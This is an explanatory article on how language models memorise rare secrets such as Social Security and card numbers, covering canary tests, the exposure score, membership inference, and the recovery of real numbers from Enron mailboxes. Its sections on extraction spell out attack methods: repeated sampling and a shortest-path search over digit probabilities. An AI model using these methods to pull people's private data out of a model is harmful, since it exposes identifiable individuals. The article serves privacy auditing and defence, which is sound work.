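# How Generative Models Memorise Rare Sensitive Strings and Leak Them in What They Generate

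## How a generative model can store and repeat a secret

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples and then produces new material of the same kind, such as text, pictures or rows of a table. It learns general patterns, but it can also store details of single examples and later reproduce them for people who never saw the originals. Computer scientists call this memorisation. It matters for privacy when the detail is a secret, like a bank card number that somebody once typed into an email.

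Suppose a company trains a text-completion model on its users' emails, and one user once wrote out a Social Security number, the nine-digit number that identifies a person to the US government. A stranger types "my social security number is" and the software finishes the sentence with that user's digits. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) described this scenario in *The Secret Sharer* and tested a small version of it. They added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to about five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network to predict the next character. When they typed the sentence as far as "078-", the model supplied the rest. In repeats of the experiment, the model could complete the number from its first two to four digits. Slides for the same work show a test in which Carlini and colleagues planted a different number. The model completed "Nicholas's Social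 Security Number is" first with "disappointed in an", then with "20th in the state", then with a garbled string starting with 2812, and finally with the exact number. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, credits this research with the first practical demonstration of extracting training data from a generative language model.

### From probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which may be words, parts of words or, in the small network above, single characters. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "Mary had a little", a decent model of English gives "lamb" a high probability and "the" a low one. The probability of a whole string is the product of these steps:

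Pr(x₁ … xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

A model that has learnt only that some digit comes next gives each digit of a nine-digit number a probability of about one in ten, and the whole number about one in a billion. If training raises the probability of each correct digit to 0.9, the probability of the whole number rises to about 0.39. The number's log-perplexity (the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, a measure of surprise in bits) drops from about 30 to about 1.4.

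Training brings about such a lift in small steps. The training program feeds the model a batch of text and computes the loss, which is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next. It then works out in which direction to nudge each of the model's parameters, or weights, so that the loss shrinks:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L

Here θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the slope of the loss and η for the size of the step. The loss on a token falls only when that token's probability rises, so a typical step makes the text in the batch a little more probable. The same arithmetic applies to a rule of grammar and to a digit of somebody's card number. Developers often train on the whole dataset several times, and each pass (an epoch) repeats this effect.

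A decoding rule then turns the probabilities into text. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. A temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, and top-k sampling first discards all but the k most likely tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. Beam search keeps several of the most likely partial strings, extends each one and returns the best complete string, so a string with one unlikely character near the start can still be returned.

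The choice of decoding rule affects which secrets come out. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia 12B, an openly available language model, the first 50 tokens of a training text and looked for the next 50. Greedy decoding got the first 36 right, but the model ranked the correct 37th token second most likely, so the output diverged from there. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step produced the entire passage 16.2 per cent of the time, or once in about six tries on average. The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance in a single try, so thirteen tries give roughly a 90 per cent chance. The failed tries may not hinder a thief much, since there are other ways to check whether a card number or a phone number is real.

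### Sensitive strings and why rarity matters

Sensitive strings identify a person or give access to something. They include payment card numbers, national identity numbers, email and home addresses, phone numbers and passwords. An unusual combination of ordinary words can be just as revealing. For example, a few technical terms together can disclose a trade secret.

A rare string of this kind usually belongs to one person, so its appearance points to that person, unlike a common phrase such as "see you on Monday". The string is also unnecessary for the model's task, since a model can write excellent emails without anyone's card number in its weights. Carlini and colleagues call it unintended memorisation when a model retains details that are unrelated to its task and cannot improve its accuracy.

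Such strings are also unpredictable, so a model can get them right only by storing them. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, showed this with invented files on job applicants, each containing a portal number that a hidden rule computed from other details in the file. The model learnt an easy rule within a few passes and memorised almost nothing, because it could work the numbers out. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model could lower the loss only by tying each number to the applicant's name and ID, and memorisation went up. A phone number in an email resembles the hard case, since nothing around it predicts the digits.

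Rarity alone, however, does not make a model memorise a string. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments, which found that models memorise a sequence better if it is long, surprising and often repeated. A model is therefore less likely to memorise a number that occurs once than the same number repeated fifty times. But if it does memorise the number, the harm falls on an identifiable person, and the usual checks on training will probably not detect the memorisation.

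### Overtraining and memorisation

Developers usually check for overtraining by tracking validation loss, which is the loss on data they set aside and never train on. At first, the loss falls on both the training data and the validation data. A model is overtrained when its training loss keeps falling but its validation loss has started to rise. Memorisation can seem like a symptom of overtraining.

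In the Social Security experiment, though, Carlini and colleagues stopped training at the lowest validation loss, and the model had still memorised the number. In another run, they deliberately overtrained a model on a twentieth of the news text. Loss on unseen text reached its minimum at the tenth pass, and the exposure of a planted number (how far it outranks the other numbers that could have stood in its place) peaked at the same point. The model therefore memorised the number while it was still learning useful things. Carlini (2019), in *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks*, distinguishes overfitting, the broader term for the trouble overtraining causes across a whole dataset, from unintended memorisation, which concerns one item.

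Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found a different curve when they studied fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, using student essays, clinical cases and the invented applicants. Memorisation kept rising after the validation minimum and levelled off at roughly ten times as many passes. The results may differ because the other study trained a small network from scratch, while this one used larger pretrained models. Both groups found memorisation at the validation minimum, where a careful developer would stop training. Stopping there is still worthwhile, and it prevented much of the memorisation in the fine-tuning experiments. But it does not guarantee protection for any particular string, unlike differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result.

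A low average error is little evidence that a model hasn't memorised a secret. The validation set holds other records, so a card number that occurs only in the training set never enters the validation score. Memorising the number hardly changes the training loss either. In a text of five million characters, cutting the surprise of one nine-digit number from 30 bits to zero lowers the average by 0.000006 bits per character.

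Training on ordinary records can make a model memorise rare secrets more strongly. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used a training set of 2,000 applicant files, of which 20 (one per cent) included a question about the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere else in the file. A model trained only on files with this question reached its lowest validation loss after one pass, because they held nothing general to learn. When a model was trained on the mixture, the ordinary files kept its validation loss improving for several more passes. Each pass repeated the 20 secrets, and the model memorised them far more strongly. It is therefore advisable to measure memorisation on the sensitive strings themselves, by comparing them with similar strings that the model was not trained on.

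### Membership inference and extraction

In membership inference, an attacker who already has an item tries to determine whether it was in the training data. This alone can do harm, as in NIST's example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the data discloses the diagnosis. A simple attack computes the model's loss on the item and infers membership if the loss is unusually low. Stronger attacks train reference models, some with the item and some without, and compare the target model with them.

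Extraction recovers the item itself from the model's outputs or probabilities, and success at membership inference does not imply success at extraction. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, attacked a model of 140 million parameters and took the 1,000 texts that their attack marked most confidently as training data. Of these, 713 were training data. They then measured how likely the model was to continue each text correctly from its first 50 tokens. Even the easiest of the 713 to extract would have needed about 230,000 tries for a 90 per cent chance of success. The model was trained on each text only once, among some seven million, so the figures could be quite different for text that recurs.

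Memorisation does not guarantee extraction either. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) treat a string's probability as evidence of memorisation if it is too high for general predictability to explain, but they count the string as extracted only if the model generates it. When they tested Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model from Meta, on passages from books, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ for 50 tokens could count as evidence, because comparable text from outside the training data scored no higher. A passage that improbable would never appear in practice through sampling. Extraction also depends on the prompt. Carlini describes a model that did not produce a planted nine-digit number after the phrase that introduced it, but completed the number correctly when given the first four digits. A failed attempt at extraction is therefore weak evidence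 that a model has not stored a string.

### Memory, breach or copying

When a chatbot prints a stranger's phone number, memory is only one possible explanation.

A memorised number sits in the model's weights, so deleting the original email after training does not remove it. By contrast, in an ordinary data breach an intruder copies a stored file, and the owner can prevent the theft by guarding or deleting that file. NIST warns that even if cryptographic methods keep the data confidential throughout training, the resulting model can still leak it. The European Data Protection Board's opinion on AI models (EDPB, 2024) holds that a model trained on personal data does not automatically count as anonymous. National authorities must judge case by case and consider, among other things, how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model, including by probabilistic means.

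A model can leak a secret by copying it from the prompt. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents in a database and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. A user who asks for a row of the database may then get it back word for word. This is a real leak, but the information came from the prompt, so preventing it requires controlling what goes into the prompt. Cooper and colleagues gave a model 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere and asked it to repeat them. It repeated both sets at the same rate, so the repetitions were not evidence of memorisation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues rule out copying with a closed-book test. They remove the applicant's file from the prompt, leave only the name and ID, and ask for the phone number. Apart from a lucky guess, a correct answer must then come from the model's weights.

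### What an outsider can get at

The danger of a memorised number depends on how much access an outsider has to the model. Access is greatest when the weights are public, as some developers choose to make them. Anyone who downloads them can compute the probability of any string and try as many prompts as their hardware allows, with no company limiting requests or filtering answers. They can also train the model further, which NIST lists as a way to extract personal details from the original training data.

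Some services keep the weights private but return token probabilities. Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker with this access, who can score candidate secrets and pick the one with the lowest log-perplexity without waiting for the secret to appear in generated text. They estimate that scoring every nine-digit identity number would take a few hours on a graphics processor. Scoring every 16-digit card number would take thousands of years, but a search that builds up the most likely numbers digit by digit needs only tens of thousands of queries. Membership inference can take even less computation. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) presents an attack on fine-tuned models that requires no training and runs the text once through the target and once through the public model it was fine-tuned from.

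Most chatbot users see only the generated text. They can choose their prompts and repeat them, but extracting a string with a tiny probability would take too many attempts to be practical. In their work on repeated sampling, Hayes and colleagues suggest that a provider could therefore cap requests below the number an extraction would need.

Finally, an outsider may have only a fixed file of synthetic data, records that a model generated to stand in for real ones. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025) treats this as the realistic case for organisations that publish such data but keep the model to themselves, since a leak can then occur only through the file. The outsider cannot prompt the model, and Meeus and colleagues measured how much this protects the training data by planting canaries, or artificial secrets, in it. A canary had to occur eight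 times as often for a membership attack on the synthetic text to work as well as one on the model. The strangest canaries, which the model memorised best, left the least trace in the ordinary reviews and news items it generated. Even so, the attacks on the synthetic text did clearly better than guessing. If a real number does appear in a published file, the publisher cannot recall the copies that readers already have.

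## A random number planted in a small text model

In the Social Security test, the model completed the planted number once someone typed its first two to four digits. A yes-or-no result like this can't be used to compare two models or detect a number that a model has partly memorised. Carlini and colleagues therefore devised a score called exposure, and used the same small model to find out what raises it and what fails to lower it.

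### The model and its canary

The model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one piece at a time and carries a running summary forward. It had two layers of 200 units and about 600,000 parameters. The five megabytes of financial news came from the Penn Treebank, a collection that language researchers had long used to compare their models.

One extra sentence, such as "The random number is 281265017", was added to this text. The opening words are fixed and the digits are random, so nothing in the financial news makes 281265017 a more likely ending than any other nine digits. If the trained model assigns it a higher probability than any of the other 999,999,999 possibilities, the likely cause is the added sentence.

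In a talk on the work, Carlini and colleagues summarise the test in four steps: generate a canary, insert it in the training data, train the model, and compare the canary's likelihood with that of other candidates. If no signal appears, the tester inserts more copies until one does.

The model is too small to hold a full copy of its training text, since the news text compresses to 1.7 megabytes and the model to 0.6. Yet in 80 per cent of repeated training runs, the canary was the most likely of the billion possible numbers, and in the rest it was in the top ten. Carlini and colleagues could not fully explain this. They conjecture that the limited space forces the model to replace ordinary text with general rules, but random digits follow no rule, so the model can still store them exactly.

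### From surprise to exposure

The derivation starts from log-perplexity, which adds up the model's surprise at each character:

Px(x₁ … xₙ) = −log₂ Pr(x₁ … xₙ) = Σ −log₂ Pr(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

This number is hard to interpret alone, because long strings score higher than short ones and a better model gives lower scores to nearly all sensible text. A fair comparison needs strings of the same form. The tester computes the log-perplexity of the sentence with each value in R, the set of all values that could have filled the blanks, and sorts the results from lowest to highest. The canary's position in this list is its rank, and rank 1 means that the model gives it the highest probability.

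The next step converts the rank into guesses. Someone trying to find the number without the model has no reason to prefer one value to another, and on average will have to go through half of them, or |R|/2. Someone with the model can try the values in order of rank and will reach the canary after exactly as many guesses as its rank. Access to the model thus cuts the work by a factor of

(|R| / 2) / rank

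This factor can be anything from less than one to hundreds of millions, so a logarithm makes it easier to handle. Taking log₂ gives log₂|R| − log₂ rank − 1. Carlini and colleagues drop the constant 1, and the lowest possible score becomes zero:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂ rank

For a nine-digit canary, |R| is 10⁹ and log₂|R| is about 29.9. A canary at rank 1 has the maximum exposure, 29.9 bits. At rank 1,000,000, which is in the top thousandth of the list, the exposure is 29.9 − 19.9, or about 10 bits. If the model had learnt nothing about the canary, it would rank roughly halfway down the list, at 500 million, where the exposure is 1 bit.

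A random number that the model never saw has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of reaching an exposure of n by luck. That is about 1 in 1,024 for an exposure of 10 and 1 in a billion for the maximum.

### Estimating the rank without a billion scores

Scoring every candidate is infeasible for a 16-digit number, and even for nine digits it takes too long to repeat at every stage of training. Carlini and colleagues therefore use two approximations, both based on rewriting the exposure formula. Rank divided by |R| is the share of candidates whose probability under the model is at least as high as the canary's, so exposure is −log₂ of that share.

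The tester can estimate the share of alternatives that score at least as well as the canary by scoring a random sample of, say, 1,000. If 125 do at least as well, the share is one in eight and the exposure is about 3. This method works well when memorisation is weak but badly when it is strong. If none of the 1,000 matches or beats the canary, the tester learns only that the exposure is probably above eight. Confirming a rank near the top of a billion would take roughly a billion samples.

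For strongly memorised canaries they fit a curve instead. The log-perplexities of the alternatives pile up in a hump with one tail longer than the other, and a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve with an adjustable lean, has about the same shape. The tester fits the curve ρ to a modest sample and computes the area under it up to the canary's own score:

exposure ≈ −log₂ ∫₀^Px(canary) ρ(x) dx

Carlini and colleagues checked the fit against the scores of all billion candidates. The curve matched them closely, and a standard goodness-of-fit test on a million samples found no significant difference. The estimate still depends on the far end of the tail, where the sample has few or no points. Because the smooth curve doesn't stop at rank 1, it can return 31 or 38 bits for a nine-digit canary, although the exact formula's maximum is 29.9. A value of about 30 or more means the canary probably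 ranks first. This interpretation was correct most of the time when the researchers used a search algorithm to count the numbers that outranked the canary.

### Why a top rank does not make a likely output

Carlini and colleagues list the 20 most likely sentences under one trained model. The table below gives six of them, with exposure calculated from each rank using the exact formula. The last column gives the chance of drawing the sentence in one try, calculated from its log-perplexity.

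| Rank | Number after "The random number is" | Log-perplexity (bits) | Exposure at this rank | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 281265017 (the canary) | 14.63 | 29.9 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 2 | 281265117 | 18.56 | 28.9 | 1 in 390,000 |
| 3 | 281265011 | 19.01 | 28.3 | 1 in 530,000 |
| 4 | 286265117 | 20.65 | 27.9 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 5 | 528126501 | 20.88 | 27.6 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| 20 | 286265177 | 22.78 | 25.6 | 1 in 7.2 million |

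The canary has the highest possible exposure, and the model assigns it about 15 times the probability of the next most likely candidate. Even so, it would appear only about once in 25,000 draws, and a 90 per cent chance of seeing it would take about 58,000. Exposure measures only the canary's rank, not how much more likely it is than the other candidates, and with a billion candidates even the top-ranked one can have a very low probability.

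These odds assume that the score covers the whole sentence, as the definition of log-perplexity implies, and that sampling follows the model's probabilities without adjustment. Part of the 14.63 bits then comes from the words "The random number is". If a person types those words, the model only has to generate the digits, so the chance of getting them is at least one in 25,000. Including the opening words in the score doesn't change the ranking, because all candidates share them.

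Most of the other numbers in the table are the canary with one or two digits changed. The fifth is the canary shifted one place to the right, with a new 5 in front, as if the model had stored the sequence of digits more firmly than its starting point.

A direct test of sampling gave even longer odds. For another fully memorised nine-digit secret, Carlini and colleagues needed about ten million random fillings for a 90 per cent chance of hitting it. That is still only a hundredth of the guesses needed to try every number.

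Researchers still use exposure, and they still need to distinguish it from recovery. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) applied it at OpenAI to current models fine-tuned on records with planted codes. They separately report how often the model produces the code, because even a code at rank 1 may not appear under greedy decoding if the model assigns a higher probability to starting with a wrong digit or something other than a digit.

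### When memorisation sets in

To watch memorisation develop, Carlini and colleagues put the canary near the start of the news text, turned off the usual shuffling and estimated the canary's exposure after every batch. The exposure jumped whenever the model trained on the batch with the canary, then drifted and sometimes fell while the model trained on other text. It was 3 after one epoch and 8 after three.

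The first of these figures, an exposure of 3, is weak evidence, since one in eight unseen numbers would reach it by chance. Strictly, it means that the canary ranks in the top eighth of possible numbers, although Carlini and colleagues describe it as eight times more likely than a random alternative. An exposure of 8 is stronger evidence, because chance would produce it only once in 256 times. By the formula for guesses, it also reduces the guesses needed to find the number by a factor of 128.

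In the overtrained run, exposure peaked at the tenth epoch, but after only five epochs someone who knew the first half of the canary could have extracted the rest. The estimated exposure fell by a statistically significant amount between the tenth epoch and the fortieth, but the canary stayed at rank 1 throughout, so the drop made no practical difference to an attacker. The estimate fell while the rank didn't only because the fitted curve also reflects how far the canary is from the other candidates.

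### Architecture, size and batch

Carlini and colleagues compared network designs with about 620,000 parameters each, and all of them memorised the canary, though to different degrees. The recurrent designs, which read text in sequence as the LSTM does, reached exposures of 35 to 38. The convolutional designs, which look at a sliding window of characters, reached 18 to 24. The convolutional designs were also poorer language models, with a test loss of 1.24 to 1.29 against 1.16 to 1.18 for the recurrent ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the design from the effect of how well the model predicts text.

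Batch size is the number of examples that the training program averages before each adjustment of the weights. Larger batches mostly increased exposure, although one might expect them to dilute a single canary. In the smallest LSTM, with 50 units per layer, exposure rose from 1.7 with batches of 16 to 15.7 with batches of 1,024. In the largest, with 250 units, it rose from 6.4 to a peak of 35.4 at batches of 128 and then fell to 24.4. Carlini and colleagues conclude that larger batches increase memorisation, but in the largest model this held only up to batches of 128. Models of the same size ended with nearly identical losses, so comparing their losses would not have revealed these differences. Small batches could partly remedy the problem, but they make training slow and hard to spread over many processors. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight updates, made no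 significant difference once the researchers compared models of equal accuracy.

Larger LSTMs memorised more in that experiment, but size was not the only factor. Carlini and colleagues also tested a ready-made word-level model with 48 million parameters, 80 times as many as the small model. Its vocabulary had no entry for a nine-digit number, so they wrote the canary as separate digits in one run and as number words ("one two three") in another. The exposures were 25 and 12, respectively. The larger model could have memorised the entire text, but it memorised the canary less than the small model did.

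The form of the secret also matters. With one model partway through training, a tester who knew only that the secret was nine digits measured an exposure of 6.1, while one who also knew the five unusual characters on either side measured 7.5. This difference came only from the tester's ability to detect what the model had memorised. When the researchers trained a separate model on a number with a hyphen between every two digits, exposure at the same stage reached 11.1. A fixed layout, such as that of a Social Security number, may make a secret easier to extract.

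### Repetition and company

Repeating a secret raises its exposure quickly, and Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in a translation model too. They took a public implementation of neural machine translation and its standard training set of about 100,000 sentences in English and Vietnamese. They added an English sentence of the form "My social security number is", followed by a number, together with its Vietnamese counterpart. A translation model predicts each word from the source sentence and the words it has already produced, so they computed log-perplexity given both. The exposure was 10 with the pair inserted once, 21 with two insertions and 33 with four, at which point the researchers could extract the number. A customer's number could easily occur four times in a company's correspondence.

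When numbers were inserted only once, the small LSTM was less likely to memorise any given one if the training data contained others. A single number was extractable 80 per cent of the time. With ten different numbers, the share fell to 11 per cent, and with a hundred it fell to 1 per cent. In each of these cases the model memorised about one of the numbers, apparently at random. But when 500 different numbers were inserted five times each, the model memorised 98 per cent of them.

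Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the presence of more frequently repeated canaries can also raise a rare canary's exposure. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, to classify bank customers' queries, and attached four-digit codes to some of them as canaries. When every canary appeared four times, the median exposure was 3.36. When the training run also contained canaries with many more repetitions, those that appeared four times reached 13.29, the maximum for four digits. The total number of canary appearances differed between the two designs, and the cause is still unknown. A tester who plants one rare canary may get a reassuring score that would not hold for a rare secret in a file full of similar secrets.

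Exposure also depends on when the secret appears in training, and the effect of timing depends on the learning rate η, the size of each step. With a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.68 when the secret appeared eight times in the first fifth of training and 13.29 when it appeared eight times in the last fifth. Many developers, however, shrink the steps as training goes on, so a late secret is more recent but the steps that could store it are smaller. Under such a schedule the order reversed, with medians of 8.76 for early appearances and 1.32 for late ones.

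The largest effect in these experiments came from whether the model could copy the secret from its input, which the LSTM tests never varied. In one version of the training data, the customer's query contained the code that the model had to repeat in its answer. In another, the researchers blanked the code out of the query and left it only in the answer. They then tested both models with the code hidden. The model trained on blanked queries reached the maximum exposure after 16 appearances of the code. The model that could copy stayed below 1.2 after 64 appearances, which is close to what guessing would give. As with the job applicants' portal numbers that followed an easy rule, memorising the answer does little to improve a model's predictions when the model can get it from the input. Testing with a canary that differs from the real records in this respect can badly overestimate or underestimate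 their risk.

### Why regularisation did not help

Regularisation techniques keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. If memorisation were a form of overfitting, these techniques should reduce it. Carlini and colleagues tested three of them.

Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. On the full news text, it changed neither the validation loss nor the exposure, which is unsurprising because the model was too small to overfit that much text. The researchers repeated the test on a twentieth of the text, where the model did overfit. Weight decay reduced the overfitting but did not change the memorisation.

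Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so that the model cannot rely on any one of them. Carlini and colleagues trained ten models at each of several dropout rates from zero to 90 per cent. Accuracy held up at rates up to 20 per cent but suffered above 30 per cent. Memorisation did not decline significantly at rates up to 20 per cent.

Quantisation rounds the weights of a finished model so that they take up less space. The researchers allowed each weight only 256 different values, so it needed 8 bits instead of 32. The loss rose from 1.18 to 1.19, and the canary was still at rank 1.

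A plausible reason all three techniques failed is that they act on the model's general fit, to which one nine-digit number contributes almost nothing. Training can reduce a penalty on the weights by making the model fit slightly less well elsewhere, while the digits stay memorised.

Research on larger models supports most of this. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces memorisation in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Weight decay causes some forgetting in the smaller models, but the effect weakens as the models grow. In the largest ones, weight decay on average pushes slightly towards memorisation.

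*Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) tested quantisation on passages that three Pythia models were known to reproduce, giving each model the first 32 tokens and checking whether it produced the next 32 exactly. Rounding to 8 bits preserved at least 97 per cent of the memorised passages, in line with the LSTM result. Rounding to 4 bits removed more. With the better of two common 4-bit formats, 39 per cent survived in the 160-million-parameter model, 27 per cent in the 410-million-parameter model and 72 per cent in the billion-parameter model. Sasi reads this as a sign that more survives as models grow, but three sizes are weak evidence of a trend, especially as the share fell before it rose. The billion-parameter model lost only about 4 per cent of its general ability, so a developer who compresses a similar model this way keeps most of its memorised text along with most of its ability.

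Techniques aimed at memorisation itself have done better. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) compares remedies for fine-tuning. Stopping early, at a point chosen by watching for memorised phrases, left 8.29 per cent of the tested phrases memorised on average. A penalty on learning such phrases left 5.45 per cent and reduced performance less. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open models with up to 70 billion parameters, trained with the Goldfish loss, which leaves out selected tokens so that the model is never trained to predict every token of a passage. When passages from old books were planted in the training data, the model's continuations resembled the originals no more than the baseline did, however often a passage had appeared. Both results concern running text. A nine-digit number is short, and if the loss skips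 only one or two of its digits, the model may still learn the rest and leave a thief few values to try.

Of the defences in the LSTM study, only training with differential privacy brought exposure close to chance level without removing the secret from the data.

### Limits, and exposure as a membership test

According to Carlini and colleagues, a tester must know the format of a secret to use exposure, because the method ranks the secret against a list of alternatives. Such a list is easy to make for a card number but hard for a confidential sentence, which could have been worded in countless ways. When the format is known, the formula applies quite generally. For example, *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) uses it on models that predict people's movements.

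The second condition is access to the model's probabilities. A developer always has this access, and Google used the test on Smart Compose, its email-completion feature. A user who sees only the generated text cannot compute a rank. Carlini and colleagues' talk describes exposure as a lower bound on what the model has memorised. A high score demonstrates memorisation, but a low one can also mean that the tester chose the wrong prompt or format.

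The score also depends on the list of alternatives. In a test with image-reading models, Schwarzschild and colleagues planted codes that could take about nine trillion values and compared each with 19,999 random decoys. A planted code that ranks above all the decoys gets the maximum score of 14.29 bits. Hundreds of millions of other possible codes could still rank above it, so ranking first among the decoys is much weaker evidence of memorisation than ranking first among all possible values.

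Later researchers made use of this dependence by treating exposure as a membership test. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) uses reference strings as the alternatives. The tester draws them in the same way as the canaries but keeps them out of the training data, so a canary's exposure measures how well its loss separates it from strings the model was not trained on.

The first benefit is a baseline for a model that has memorised nothing. Canaries and references are then in random order, so the median exposure is 1, a quarter of the canaries exceed 2, and the mean is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. The mean is higher than the median because a few canaries rank high by chance, which is why Jagielski prefers the median. An average exposure of 1.4 over many canaries is therefore no evidence of memorisation, although it may look like a small positive result.

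The second benefit is a link to differential privacy, whose parameter ε limits how well any membership test can do. Suppose an attacker declares every string with a lower loss than the median canary to be training data. By the definition of a median, this catches half the canaries, so the true positive rate is 0.5. The false positive rate is the share of references with an equally low loss, which is about 2 to the power of minus the median exposure. In its simplest form (with δ at zero), differential privacy guarantees that the true positive rate is at most e^ε times the false positive rate. Rearranging gives

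ε ≥ ln 2 × (median exposure − 1)

A median exposure of 8 implies that ε is at least 4.9. ε limits the effect of a single record, so if each canary was in the training data four times, the tester must divide by four, which lowers the bound to 1.2. The calculation also treats the measured rates as exact, so a proper audit has to allow for sampling error.

The median is a poor guide to the few records that a model memorises best. Jagielski therefore recommends stricter thresholds, which produce very few false positives, when there are enough canaries. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses such a threshold. Its tests use 3,000 canaries in the training data and 3,000 outside it, and its results include the share of planted canaries that an attack identifies while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of the others.

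## Card and Social Security numbers in the Enron emails

A model might memorise a planted canary such as "The random number is 281265017" only because it looks odd in the middle of financial news. Carlini and colleagues thought this unlikely, but they repeated the test on emails in which people had typed real card and Social Security numbers.

The emails came from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission investigated the company and publicly released Enron employees' emails. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports that the collection contains more than 600,000 emails from about 150 users, though the cleaned versions that researchers download are somewhat smaller.

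### Ten secrets in six mailboxes

Carlini and colleagues kept only the body of each email and removed attachments, quoted replies, automatic messages and company-wide mail. They sorted the rest by sender and trained a separate character-level model for each person who had sent at least one secret. Each mailbox held between 1.7 and 5.7 megabytes of text, about as much as the financial news. They again stopped training at the lowest validation loss.

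Six senders had typed a total of four card numbers and six Social Security numbers, and the researchers recovered three of the ten. The last column of the table below gives each number's approximate rank among all numbers of the same length, calculated from its exposure (a score, in bits, for how far a secret outranks its alternatives).

| Sender | Secret | Times in the mailbox | Exposure | Recovered | Approximate rank |
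|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Card | 2 | 52 | Yes | 2 |
| B | Social Security | 2 | 13 | No | 120,000 |
| C | Social Security | 1 | 22 | No | 240 |
| C | Social Security | 1 | 16 | No | 15,000 |
| C | Social Security | 1 | 10 | No | 980,000 |
| D | Social Security | 3 | 32 | Yes | 1 |
| F | Social Security | 1 | 13 | No | 120,000 |
| G | Card | 1 | 48 | Yes | 35 |
| G | Card | 1 | 36 | No | 145,000 |
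| G | Card | 1 | 29 | No | 19 million |

Researchers extracted sender D's Social Security number, which had an exposure of 32, but not sender G's card number, which had an exposure of 36. The exposure needed depends on how many numbers are possible. There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so a Social Security number ranks as the most likely at an exposure of about 30. A 16-digit card number has ten million times as many alternatives and needs about 53. At 36, the model still assigned a higher probability to some 145,000 other card numbers.

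The ranks are only estimates. Sender G's other card number was estimated at 48 bits, also short of 53, so either the estimate was a few bits too low or the search found the number slightly below the top of the list.

An unrecovered number isn't necessarily safe. If the estimate is right, sender C's best-memorised Social Security number ranked about 240th out of a billion, and a thief who could check candidates could try 240 of them. The low scores, however, are weaker evidence of memorisation than they would be for a random canary, because until 2011 the first three digits of a Social Security number reflected the applicant's address. A model that had learned only those three digits, from other numbers in the mailbox, would give an exposure of about 11.

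Repetition alone doesn't explain the pattern. One of the recovered card numbers occurred only once, whereas sender B's Social Security number occurred twice and reached an exposure of only 13. Ten secrets in six mailboxes of different sizes are too few to separate the causes. The experiment does answer the objection about canaries, because nobody planted these numbers and the models memorised some of them completely.

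Carlini and colleagues give two running times for the recovery, either of which would be practical for a thief. They report under an hour in the caption of their results table and a few hours in the text.

### Searching a tree instead of a list

Scoring every possible card number is impractical, so the researchers used a search that could skip most of them. They arranged the candidates as a tree. The root is an empty string, each branch adds one digit, and each complete number sits at the end of a path. A branch's length, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that digit, so less likely digits have longer branches. The lengths along a path add up to the log-perplexity of the whole number, so the shortest path leads to the most likely number. To find it, the researchers adapted Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

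Suppose a secret has two digits, and the model gives 4 a probability of 1/2 as the first digit, 7 a probability of 1/4 and each of the other eight digits 1/32. The surprisal of a digit, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, is then 1 bit for 4, 2 bits for 7 and 5 bits for each of the others. After a 4, each possible second digit has a probability of 1/10, or 3.3 bits. After a 7, the model gives 2 a probability of 1/2, or 1 bit, and each of the other nine digits 1/18, or 4.2 bits. The search program keeps a list of unfinished and finished numbers and always takes the one with the lowest total surprisal next.

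| Step | Cheapest entry | What the program does | Cheapest entries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty string (0 bits) | Adds the ten first digits | 4 (1 bit), 7 (2 bits) |
| 2 | 4 (1 bit) | Adds 40 to 49 | 7 (2 bits), 40 to 49 (4.3 bits each) |
| 3 | 7 (2 bits) | Adds 70 to 79 | 72 (3 bits), 40 to 49 (4.3 bits each) |
| 4 | 72 (3 bits) | Stops, because the number is complete | |

The most likely number is 72, with a probability of 1/8. Everything else on the list already has a probability below 1/8, and adding a digit can never raise it. The program can therefore skip the 80 numbers that begin with a digit other than 4 or 7. It needs only three sets of probabilities from the model, for the first digit, the digit after 4 and the digit after 7. Greedy decoding would have started with 4 and ended on a number with a probability of only 1/20.

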